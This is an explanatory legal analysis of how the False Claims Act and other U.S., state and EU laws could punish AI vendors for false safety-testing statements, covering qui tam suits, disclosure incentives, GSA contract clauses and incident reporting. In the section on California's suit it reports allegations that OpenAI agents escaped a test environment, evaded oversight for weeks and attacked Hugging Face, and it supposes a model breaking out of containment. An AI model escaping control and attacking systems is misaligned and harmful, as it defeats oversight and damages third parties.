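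Eimer Stahl expects the faster schedule to lead to more suits in which relators proceed alone, because government lawyers who run out of time are more likely to decline than to join. A shortage of government lawyers may add to the problem. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Brain Drain Hampers Push to Speed Benefits Fraud Lawsuits* (2026) reports that lawyers on both sides wondered whether departures from the Justice Department since the start of President Trump's second term would undermine the plan. The same shortage would affect a case that requires government lawyers to understand AI evaluations.

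### The constitutional challenge

The government's power to dismiss these suits is also one of the best arguments that they are constitutional. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a relator sued her employer in 2019 over alleged Medicare fraud. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case in September 2024, ruling that qui tam suits violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause.

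The Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States. Under a Supreme Court test, an officer holds a continuing position and exercises significant government authority. Mizelle concluded that relators are officers because they prosecute claims for the United States and exercise substantial enforcement power, though nobody in government appoints them.

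Clarissa Zafirov, the relator, answered that she was a private party pursuing a private interest, and that relators have neither significant authority nor a continuing position. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit reversed Mizelle's ruling solely because relators don't hold a continuing position. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a relator's role ends with the case, pays at most once and can't pass to someone else. The court didn't decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

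It also sent back to Mizelle two other arguments, based on the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Opponents say that Congress can't give part of this job to private people whom the president did not choose and cannot fire. Defenders reply that Congress has authorized qui tam suits since its first years, and that the government can take over, settle or dismiss any of them. Shumate's memo supports this defense by stressing the department's "ultimate control" over cases that relators run.

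The Justice Department has defended qui tam suits even as it dismisses some of them. It told the Eleventh Circuit that the court could decide the two remaining arguments itself because both were purely legal, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Landmark Constitutional Challenge*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that the department has also intervened in another pending case to defend the suits.

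For now, relators can sue everywhere in the country. The Eleventh Circuit has upheld the Act's qui tam provisions, and the Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already rejected constitutional challenges to them, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But two Fifth Circuit judges have called for their court to reconsider the question. The Third Circuit heard the same arguments in March 2026, in Janssen's appeal of a $1.64 billion judgment, and then appointed a mediator. Morrison Foerster described the case as still pending in October.

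The Supreme Court could settle the question. In *Polansky*, Justice Thomas wrote that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett said the Court should consider the issue in an appropriate case. Four justices must agree to hear a case, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Eleventh Circuit Reverses Zafirov, Holding That FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Are Constitutional*. If the Court doesn't take *Zafirov*, Mizelle will have to rule on the two remaining clauses.

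An AI vendor would have the most reason to raise these arguments against a relator whose case the government had declined to join. If the Supreme Court accepted them, the Justice Department could still sue vendors, and insiders could still send it evidence. But a researcher whose evidence the department ignored could not sue the vendor on the government's behalf.

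## Whether liability would make companies more honest or more silent

The vendor in the $12 million example got into trouble by answering nine questions about red-teaming. Its lawyers might conclude that it should have said less. If other companies drew the same lesson, the False Claims Act could punish a few liars but leave agencies knowing less about the models they buy.

### The argument for a chill

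Liability could lead even an honest vendor to disclose less. Suppose a vendor is about to give an agency a system card with 50 test results, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, such as a figure from the wrong version of the model. The chance that at least one result is wrong is about 40%. An honest mistake doesn't violate the Act, but the vendor might spend years in litigation showing that its mistake was honest. It could avoid nearly all of that risk by replacing the results with "We test our models rigorously."

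The vendor might also test less. The government has to prove what a company knew, and a test that reveals a danger creates that knowledge. If a test shows that a model helps with 20% of hacking attempts, the vendor must fix the problem, tell the agency or risk a lawsuit. A vendor that never ran the test avoids that choice. The Act's rule against deliberate ignorance limits this tactic, but only for a company that already knows of a substantial risk. The government would also have difficulty proving that managers canceled a test to avoid the answer, because they could say they were trying to meet a release date.

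A vendor that still finds the risk too high can stop selling to the government. A large developer would lose little by doing so if federal contracts were a small part of its revenue. Agencies would have to buy from the remaining companies, some of which might have stayed because they were careless about what they signed.

How far liability would silence companies depends on whether a contract requires the disclosure. A developer can cut ten pages from the system card on its website without losing a federal sale, since OMB's memo sets no minimum content. But if the Energy Department uses its contract clause to ask what red-teaming the developer did, refusing to answer would breach the contract. The developer could avoid the question only by giving up the sale.

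Companies would therefore probably cut back first on voluntary disclosure. That would be a loss because researchers, journalists and private customers also rely on those documents. An agency could ask for the missing detail in a contract, but the public might never see the answer, and the agency itself might get only a bland paragraph unless the contract said what the answer had to include.

### Evidence from Medicare and the stock market

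There is no public AI case to study, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023) is some of the best evidence that suits under the Act change behavior. It compares spending on the disputed kind of billing after several large, successful Medicare whistleblower cases with an estimate of what that spending would have been without the lawsuits. The estimate is based on similar billing that the suits didn't concern. About $1.9 billion in settlements deterred roughly $18.9 billion in spending, about ten dollars for every dollar recovered.

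That is a large effect, but the study selected successful cases, and Medicare is unusually well suited to deterrence. Thousands of hospitals and doctors bill for the same services, so one settlement warns all of them about a specific practice. Only a few companies sell frontier models, and they don't test or describe them in a standard way.

Medicare saves money when a hospital stops billing for unnecessary procedures, but when an AI vendor stops falsely claiming that it red-teamed its model, the agency is better off only if the vendor starts testing or admits that it doesn't. A study that counted false statements would treat the vendor's silence as a success, even though the agency would be no better off.

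Studies of shareholder lawsuits measure disclosure more directly. Companies choose whether to publish earnings forecasts, and a wrong forecast can lead to a lawsuit, so researchers can observe how disclosure changes when the law makes suing easier or harder. The two best-known natural experiments of this kind had opposite results.

Houston, Lin and colleagues, in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), studied three legal changes that altered companies' risk of being sued by shareholders. They compared affected companies with unaffected ones before and after each change. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when their legal risk fell and more when it rose, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies disclose more.

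Bourveau, Lou and Wang found the reverse in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018). They studied the effects of laws that 23 states adopted at different times between 1989 and 2005. The laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors or managers on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) by requiring shareholders to ask the board to sue first. After a state adopted such a law, the affected companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results in their annual reports.

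The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. In a typical securities class action, investors complain that they bought shares while the company was hiding bad news, so a company can protect itself by announcing the news early. A derivative suit usually accuses managers of running the company badly, and a detailed public statement may give the plaintiffs material. The studies also covered different companies and periods, which could also explain the difference.

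Liability's effect on AI vendors may depend on whether silence is also risky for them. A vendor under GSA's clause has seven days to report that it weakened its guardrails, so silence could be riskier than disclosure. That resembles the situation in which Houston and colleagues found more disclosure. A developer deciding how much to put in a voluntary system card is more like the companies Bourveau and colleagues studied, since it can usually leave out a whole subject without breaking any promise.

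Neither result applies straightforwardly to AI vendors. Securities law protects many predictions, such as earnings forecasts, when they come with proper warnings, but the False Claims Act has no such protection for reports of past tests. Both studies also mostly measured how much companies disclosed, and a longer annual report may contain more boilerplate, as could a longer system card.

### GSA's three drafts

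The history of GSA's contract clause is the closest thing in AI to a test of the argument that liability would make companies say less. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026, took comments on both, which gave companies two chances to raise concerns, and issued the final text in September.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) called for vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were truthful and politically neutral. The June draft used stricter wording, under which vendors "must ensure" both. The final text loosens this to "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity and drops most of the language about neutrality.

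| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Commercial efforts | Vendor must ensure it | Reasonable efforts |
| Reporting the vendor's own violations | No general duty | Any known violation, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Reporting weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days, if the change is material |
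| Cost of removing a failed model | Vendor pays, with no cap | Vendor pays up to a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Vendor pays up to 25% of the order |

The June draft was more favorable to vendors in other ways. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft added a written warning and a chance to fix the problem before a vendor would owe removal costs. The draft also said that vendors didn't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

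Comments on both drafts use the term "chilling effect" mostly for companies leaving the market, not for companies hiding test results. In April, the Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents contractors, warned in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that vendors could fail secret government tests for "ideology" and then owe removal costs far larger than their earnings from the contract. It said this would drive companies out of the federal market. The group repeated its warning about a chilling effect in August, under a slightly longer name.

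The August letter from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), made a more persuasive point about accuracy. No language model can guarantee truthful answers, so a vendor that promised them would break its contract whenever the model invented a fact. Under the False Claims Act, a relator could then argue that the vendor hid a known breach in every later invoice, even though the agency knew that all such models make mistakes. If the contract instead required "reasonable efforts," the relator would have to show that the vendor hadn't really tried. That would remove many weak cases while leaving a vendor that made no effort exposed to liability.

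The comments give little support to the theory that fear of the Act produced the softer wording. The Coalition's April letter doesn't mention the Act. Neither does *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from TechNet, a group representing technology companies, nor the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (Richards, 2026). All three object to liability, but the liability they describe, such as removal costs and responsibility for other companies' models, comes from the contract itself.

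The exception is a July letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The group complains that the June draft "inappropriately assigns liability to contractors both in the False Claims context" and for removal costs. The complaint is part of one sentence in an 18-page letter and concerns the neutrality and accuracy rules, not reports about safety tests, but it is direct evidence that some vendors had the Act in mind.

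The others may have thought about it too. Baker Botts had publicly linked OMB's wording on materiality to the Act, so the risk was known among contractors' lawyers. A company also has little to gain from telling a customer that it worries about being sued for fraud. But GSA's explanation for the final changes doesn't mention the Act. A spokesperson told Will that GSA wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify duties and make the clause more commercially workable. Will also quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually."

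Vendors also had reasons unrelated to lawsuits for withholding information. TechNet objected to handing over internal testing methods because doing so could expose valuable technical work. But it called the 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents "workable" if it covered only clearly defined and material events. The Coalition wanted the incident section removed, saying it duplicated existing rules.

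The threats to leave are also hard to interpret. By August, GSA had received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the draft and that some companies warned they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. Moving a sale from GSA to another agency wouldn't avoid the False Claims Act, so those companies were apparently more worried about GSA's terms than about the Act.

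GSA's price list still showed offers from five AI developers on November 25, five weeks after the clause took effect. That doesn't yet prove the threats were empty. Baker Botts reported that vendors would have had 60 days to accept the March terms or lose their place in GSA's catalog. If GSA gave them the same time after its planned November update, some wouldn't have to decide until January.

The terms that survived the comments are more informative than the companies' threats. GSA dropped its demand for truthful answers from models, which no vendor could guarantee. It kept its right to request documents about testing and the vendors' duty to report weaker guardrails, though it limited that duty to material changes. Vendors got a promise about their models' behavior softened, but they must still report certain facts about their own conduct.

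### Safety frameworks that developers loosened

Developers have also weakened their safety promises, which fits the chilling argument. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it couldn't meet its safety standards.

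False Claims Act liability is an unlikely cause of OpenAI's change, which came eight months before OMB told agencies to start collecting system cards. Anthropic's change came two months after OMB's memo, but both companies cited competition, and a developer that expects its rivals to keep going has an obvious reason not to promise that it will stop. The stated reasons aren't conclusive, since a company whose lawyers had demanded the change might not say so.

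The new wording also doesn't show whether Anthropic was worried about competitors or lawsuits, since either worry would lead a company to replace a firm promise with a flexible one. Anthropic paired the change with a plan to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which seems unlikely if its main goal was to give plaintiffs less to quote.

Transparency can also fall for reasons other than liability. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what AI developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies that disclose little, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Still, before any of these developers had faced a public False Claims Act case over safety, they were already disclosing less than the researchers wanted. Voluntary disclosure might therefore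 decline even if an agency gave up on enforcement to protect it.

### Credit for coming forward

To discourage silence, the Act offers reduced damages to companies that report themselves. To qualify for double damages instead of triple, a company must give the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and then cooperate fully. It must also come forward before anyone has started a case and before it knows of an investigation.

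A vendor may not be able to tell whether it meets the last condition, because qui tam suits begin under seal. It could discover its skipped tests on Monday, report them on Friday, and learn a year later that one of its testers had sued the week before the report. It would then have no claim to the statutory discount. This gives companies a reason to report quickly, but it also makes the reward less certain.

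The Justice Department can settle on more lenient terms than the statute provides. Its 2019 guidelines offer credit for voluntary disclosure, cooperation and corrective work, as long as the government recovers its full losses, including interest and the costs of the investigation. Verizon and Aero Turbine, which both reported themselves, paid about one and a half times restitution instead of the usual two.

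Verizon told the government in writing about the missing security controls, then hired outside investigators and sent further written reports as the investigators learned more. It settled for $4.1 million, of which $2.7 million was restitution. According to Mintz, Aero Turbine sent two written disclosures, and both Aero Turbine and Gallant identified the people responsible and shared the findings of their own investigation. Aero Turbine also fixed the problems promptly.

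An AI vendor could follow the same steps by telling the Energy Department which four versions it hadn't tested, handing over the logs, naming the manager who approved the false answers, and running the missing tests. If the department had lost 10% of the contract price, or $1.2 million, the vendor might pay $1.8 million instead of the usual $2.4 million.

That discount is too small to make a purely selfish company confess. If the company expects to pay 1.5 times the loss for reporting itself and twice the loss if the government catches it, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of getting caught is above 75%. Even if it expected to pay triple damages when caught, that chance would have to be above 50%. These figures leave out penalties and legal fees, which would make hiding less attractive, and the embarrassment of confessing, which would make it more attractive.

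The chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the discount, and it depends on insiders. If all of a company's testers know about a skipped test, and each could earn a share of the recovery, the company has good reason to fear that one of them will speak. The discount would do much less to encourage a company to report a secret that only two executives share. A bigger discount could help by making reporting worthwhile at a lower chance of getting caught. If the department charged companies that reported themselves only the amount of the loss, reporting would cost less on average than risking the usual double damages whenever the chance of getting caught was above 50%. But the department might then recover too little to pay for the investigation, and a company could skip tests knowing that it would only have to repay the loss if it confessed.

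### When companies have to report

A standard federal contract clause already prohibits some silence. It requires contractors to tell the agency's inspector general promptly, in writing, when they have credible evidence that one of their managers, employees, agents or subcontractors has committed certain crimes or violated the False Claims Act in connection with the contract. The clause applies to contracts above a threshold of several million dollars that last at least 120 days, so it would normally cover the $12 million example.

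Agencies can suspend or debar a contractor if one of its senior managers knew of such evidence and failed to report it in time. For a company with large federal sales, this threat may be a stronger reason to disclose than a discount on damages. A vendor's lawyers also can't simply advise it to say nothing once an internal review shows that staff knowingly gave the department false answers, because silence could be separate grounds for suspension or debarment.

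The duty covers much less than an agency would want to know about AI safety. A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen isn't evidence that anyone broke the law. The same is true of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, if the vendor never said the safeguards were perfect. Even for real violations, lawyers can debate what "credible" means, and a company might spend months deciding whether a tester's complaint meets the standard.

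Silence can also create liability under the Act itself, as MORSECORP's uncorrected score illustrates. A vendor that keeps billing after it learns of a skipped test risks liability if it has already told the agency the test was complete, or if the contract requires it to report the problem.

This weakens the argument that liability would chill disclosure for companies that have already made a statement or signed a duty to report, but not for a company still deciding whether to make a statement. An agency can change that by asking about red-teaming before it signs the contract.

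### Attesting to facts

An agency could reduce the risk for honest vendors by asking them to attest to what they did rather than to how the model will behave. A vendor can't know that its model will never help with a cyberattack, but it can know, for example, that on June 1 three outside specialists tried to get version 5 to do so and succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts. A dishonest vendor would also have a harder time defending a false statement about such a test than a false prediction.

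The Business Software Alliance asked GSA for a standard attestation form, partly because contractors didn't know what a valid attestation looked like. A form would also help agencies, since it is harder to be vague when filling in a specific field than when answering an open request for "documentation." The form could have fields for the model version, the test date, who did the testing, how many attempts they made, and what they found.

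The form should also let a vendor answer that it didn't run the test. If that answer automatically disqualifies the vendor, vendors will be pressured to lie or to call a quick scan a test. Instead, the agency can ask for the test, limit how its staff use the model, or pay less. Some agencies will still need to require a test for dangerous uses, and a vendor that hasn't run one should lose those sales.

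A vendor required to make factual statements could run an easy test, report the result accurately, and meet the requirement without learning much about the model. The False Claims Act can discourage the vendor from lying about the number of attempts, but the agency would still learn little from an accurate report of 200 weak attempts. The agency therefore needs staff or outside experts who can recognize a poor test.

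The Alliance also proposed that a contractor would meet its duty to check on other companies if it reasonably relied on their documents and had no "actual knowledge" of a problem. That would protect a reseller that passed on a developer's false system card in good faith. But the proposal would be too generous if it let a reseller ignore an obvious mismatch between the card and the model. A rule could let a reseller rely on a developer's signed statement but require it to follow up on warning signs it had seen.

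### Protecting incident reports

Companies may be especially reluctant to report incidents, because a good report explains what went wrong, which is what plaintiffs want to know. Congress addressed this problem for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The law directs the government to require companies in important industries to report major incidents within 72 hours. Nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a required report, and courts can't accept the report, or any document created only to prepare it, as evidence.

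The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts. If a company stored passwords in an open file, a plaintiff can still prove that with the company's logs and emails, but not with the report itself.

Aviation uses a more generous approach for individuals. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, generally can't use the reports in enforcement cases unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can also avoid a penalty by filing within ten days, though the agency may still record a violation if it learns of the violation elsewhere.

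That system succeeds partly because NASA, which receives and studies the reports, doesn't punish anyone. A different agency enforces the rules. An AI vendor that reports an incident to its contracting officer is telling the person who decides whether to keep paying it. A separate body that collected incident reports from many vendors might receive more of them, and could warn every agency using a similar model.

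The comparison with pilots is imperfect. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude usually has no financial reason to hide a pattern of such mistakes, but a vendor may have sold millions of dollars of service while falsely describing its safeguards. AI incidents also vary more than altitude errors, so it would be harder to remove details that identify the developer and still leave a useful report.

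A sensible protection for AI incident reports would follow the cyber law. It would keep a prompt, good-faith report out of evidence but leave the test logs, earlier messages and invoices available. It wouldn't protect a false report or excuse a lie the vendor told before the incident. If a model broke out of its test environment and the vendor told the agency within three days, a relator couldn't use that report to show that the containment failed. The relator could still use an email from months earlier in which an engineer warned that the vendor's description of the containment was false.

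An agency couldn't create all of this by contract. It could promise not to end a contract just because a vendor reported an incident, but its contract with the vendor doesn't normally decide what evidence a federal court may admit in a relator's case. Limiting that evidence would probably take an act of Congress, and relators' lawyers would have good reason to oppose any version that let a company keep damaging facts out of court by putting them in a report.

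### Time to correct

Many of the comments asked for time to fix problems. The Coalition's August letter proposed giving vendors 30 or 60 days after a written warning to fix a problem before they would owe removal costs. The Energy Department's clause already gives vendors a chance to fix a breach before the department withholds payment.

This works well for ordinary failures. A vendor that discovers it forgot to test a minor update could tell the agency, run the test within 30 days and keep its contract. Its employees would have less reason to hide the mistake, and the agency would get the result sooner than through a lawsuit.

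A correction period works badly if it starts only when the government notices a problem. A vendor could then skip every test, wait for a warning, and run only the tests the agency asked about, saving money on every omission that nobody found. To prevent this, the period should start when the vendor discovers the problem, and the vendor should have to notify the agency at the start of the period rather than the end. A thirty-day period would also match the deadline for reduced damages under the False Claims Act, so one report could serve both purposes.

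A chance to correct false statements shouldn't protect a vendor that knowingly made them. In the $12 million example, running the four missing tests would give the department the results it asked for, but it wouldn't change what the vendor knew when it wrote that the tests were complete. If the vendor had made an honest error and corrected it within 30 days, a relator would have little left to sue over.

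## Other laws against false AI safety statements

If a developer falsely states in a system card that it red-teamed a new model before release, the False Claims Act applies only if the statement is connected to a request for federal money. Other laws cover false statements to ordinary customers, investors and foreign regulators, who can also read the card.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a U.S. ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove the company knew the statement was false. It also expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so a developer that says it red-teamed a model should be able to produce the results.

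In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the agency said independent testing found 53% on general text. The company agreed to stop making claims it couldn't support and to notify customers, but it paid nothing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but a company that later violates an FTC order can be fined up to $53,088 per violation. The agency can sometimes win refunds for consumers, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision eliminated its quickest way to do so.

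On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each ran to more than 50 pages and requested documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Investigators could look for deception by comparing the marketing with the internal records. The FTC can also pursue unfair practices that involve no false statement, so the requests don't show which kind of case it is considering. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer and concerns possible consumer protection violations. In issuing the subpoenas, the agency hasn't accused either company of breaking the law.

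### California's suit against OpenAI

On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California filed a separate suit in mid-November over the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

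The alleged false statement resembles a false claim of red-teaming, because both describe what a company did during testing. California's allegation is probably harder to prove, since people can disagree about what "constant oversight" means. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for statements likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent. Courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI would face this risk even if it had never sold to the federal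 government.

### Securities fraud

The main U.S. securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits material falsehoods and misleading half-truths in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers shares in private companies as well as public ones. Both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors can sue. They generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and investors must also show that they relied on the falsehood and lost money because of it.

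The SEC has brought several cases over "AI washing," or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000, respectively, to settle charges that they had made false claims about their AI. Neither case was about safety testing, but investigators can check a company's claim that it red-teamed its model against its records, just as they can check a claim that it uses AI to pick stocks.

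The difficulty is showing that investors would care. Four skipped tests under a $12 million contract would hardly matter to an investor in a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, but a false statement about how the company contains its most dangerous models might matter a great deal, since an escape could lead to lawsuits or force the company to stop training.

A developer faces more legal risk when it sells shares to the public. OpenAI had filed for an initial public offering by June 2026 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A company must describe its business in a registration statement, and buyers of the shares can sue it over a material falsehood there without proving that the company knew the statement was false. If investors bought $10 billion of stock and the price fell 5% when they learned the truth, they could claim about $500 million,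 although the company could argue that other news caused the drop.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when monetary sanctions exceed $1 million. The Delphia and Global Predictions settlements, at $400,000 combined, were too small for an award.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act target false AI safety statements directly. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

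California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California law, these developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same prohibitions.

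A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with certain weapons, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A developer that lied about red-teaming its model to see whether it would help with biological weapons could therefore violate the laws. The laws probably wouldn't cover a lie about testing for political bias, unless the developer's framework had promised that test.

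The state laws require less proof of what the company knew than the False Claims Act does. They excuse a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an employee sees a red-team test on the schedule and writes that the model was red-teamed, without checking whether the test took place. That honest but careless mistake might not violate the False Claims Act, but a state could argue that it was unreasonable.

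Both states can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if it said nothing false. The federal procurement rules don't cover such failures. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and a system card can serve this purpose. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they can't withhold the summaries entirely.

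The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California can collect up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. New York can collect up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a large developer published four system cards that falsely claimed red-teaming, and each counted as a violation, it could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have taken in that $14 million in under two hours. Smaller frontier developers also may not lie about catastrophic risk, but these penalties apply only to large ones.

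Only New York's attorney general can sue for penalties under the RAISE Act. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also work on online scams, privacy and chatbots used by children, so it will have to divide its attention between these and false system cards. A separate office in New York's financial services department will collect incident reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in a required filing. That filing covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety tests.

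Neither law pays whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. However, in September James urged AI workers to use her office's portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An employee whose company lied to a state agency might do better under the state's false claims act, since both states' acts let private people sue for a share of the recovery.

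### Federal preemption

Federal efforts to override state AI laws had not displaced either law by mid-November 2026. President Trump's 2025 executive order can't repeal state statutes. It relies mainly on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding some federal funds, although StateScoop describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. New York announced its enforcement unit almost a year after the order.

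Congress could override the state laws, but the main proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in November. A court could also rule against one of the state laws before Congress acts. If Congress passes a preemption law, its wording will determine whether states can still bring cases like California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on laws that apply to every industry.

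SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. This exception should rarely protect a developer that lies, because an agency is unlikely to require a vendor to make a false statement about its tests.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the U.S. contract clauses because the Act itself requires some testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the law classifies as posing "systemic risk," must conduct and document adversarial testing. A developer that sells such a model in Europe without doing this testing can violate the law even if it never claimed to have done it.

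Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information, such as one about its red-teaming. The Act doesn't generally punish false statements on a company's website. Since August 2, 2026, the maximum fine has been 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A lower maximum, generally 1% of revenue or €7.5 million, applies to false information that companies give national authorities about other AI systems.

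EU law protects workers who report violations from retaliation but doesn't offer them a share of the fine.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Who can sue or impose a fine | What they must prove | Maximum payment | Is the whistleblower paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Justice Department or a private person | Knowing, material falsehood connected to a claim for federal money | Three times the loss, plus up to $28,619 per claim | Yes, usually 15% to 30% |
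| FTC Act | FTC | Statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Usually no fine for a first violation; up to $53,088 per violation of an order | No |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money can seek limited relief | Statement likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution | No |
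| Securities fraud rules | SEC or investors | Material falsehood connected to a securities sale, usually made knowingly or recklessly | For the SEC, about $1.2 million per violation or the company's gain, if higher; for investors, their losses | Yes, 10% to 30% if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | Materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or following a framework, unless made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation | No |
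| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Intentionally or negligently false or misleading answer to its request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, if higher | No |

The False Claims Act adds the most to these other laws when an insider has good evidence and no government lawyer wants the case. A tester can report a false system card to the FTC, the SEC or a state attorney general, but can't make any of them act. Under the False Claims Act, the tester can pursue the case alone unless the Justice Department has it dismissed. The SEC's whistleblower awards are similar in size to those under the Act, but the tester gets nothing if the SEC never brings a case.

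The Act can also produce much larger judgments than the state AI laws when a contract is large. If the government loses 10% of the value of a $200 million contract, tripled damages come to $60 million, which is 20 times New York's maximum for a single repeat violation. For a $1 contract, the state penalties would be far larger than the federal ones.

The other laws matter most for statements that no federal buyer relied on. A developer with no federal customers can still be liable for violating SB 53 or deceiving consumers, sometimes for a careless statement. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against a company that knowingly and willfully lies to an agency about something material, whether or not the company asked for money, but the standard of proof is higher than under the False Claims Act.

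One false system card could violate several of these laws. If California sued first and newspapers reported the details, the public disclosure bar might block a tester's later suit under the False Claims Act, so the tester would be safer filing before the state's case became news.
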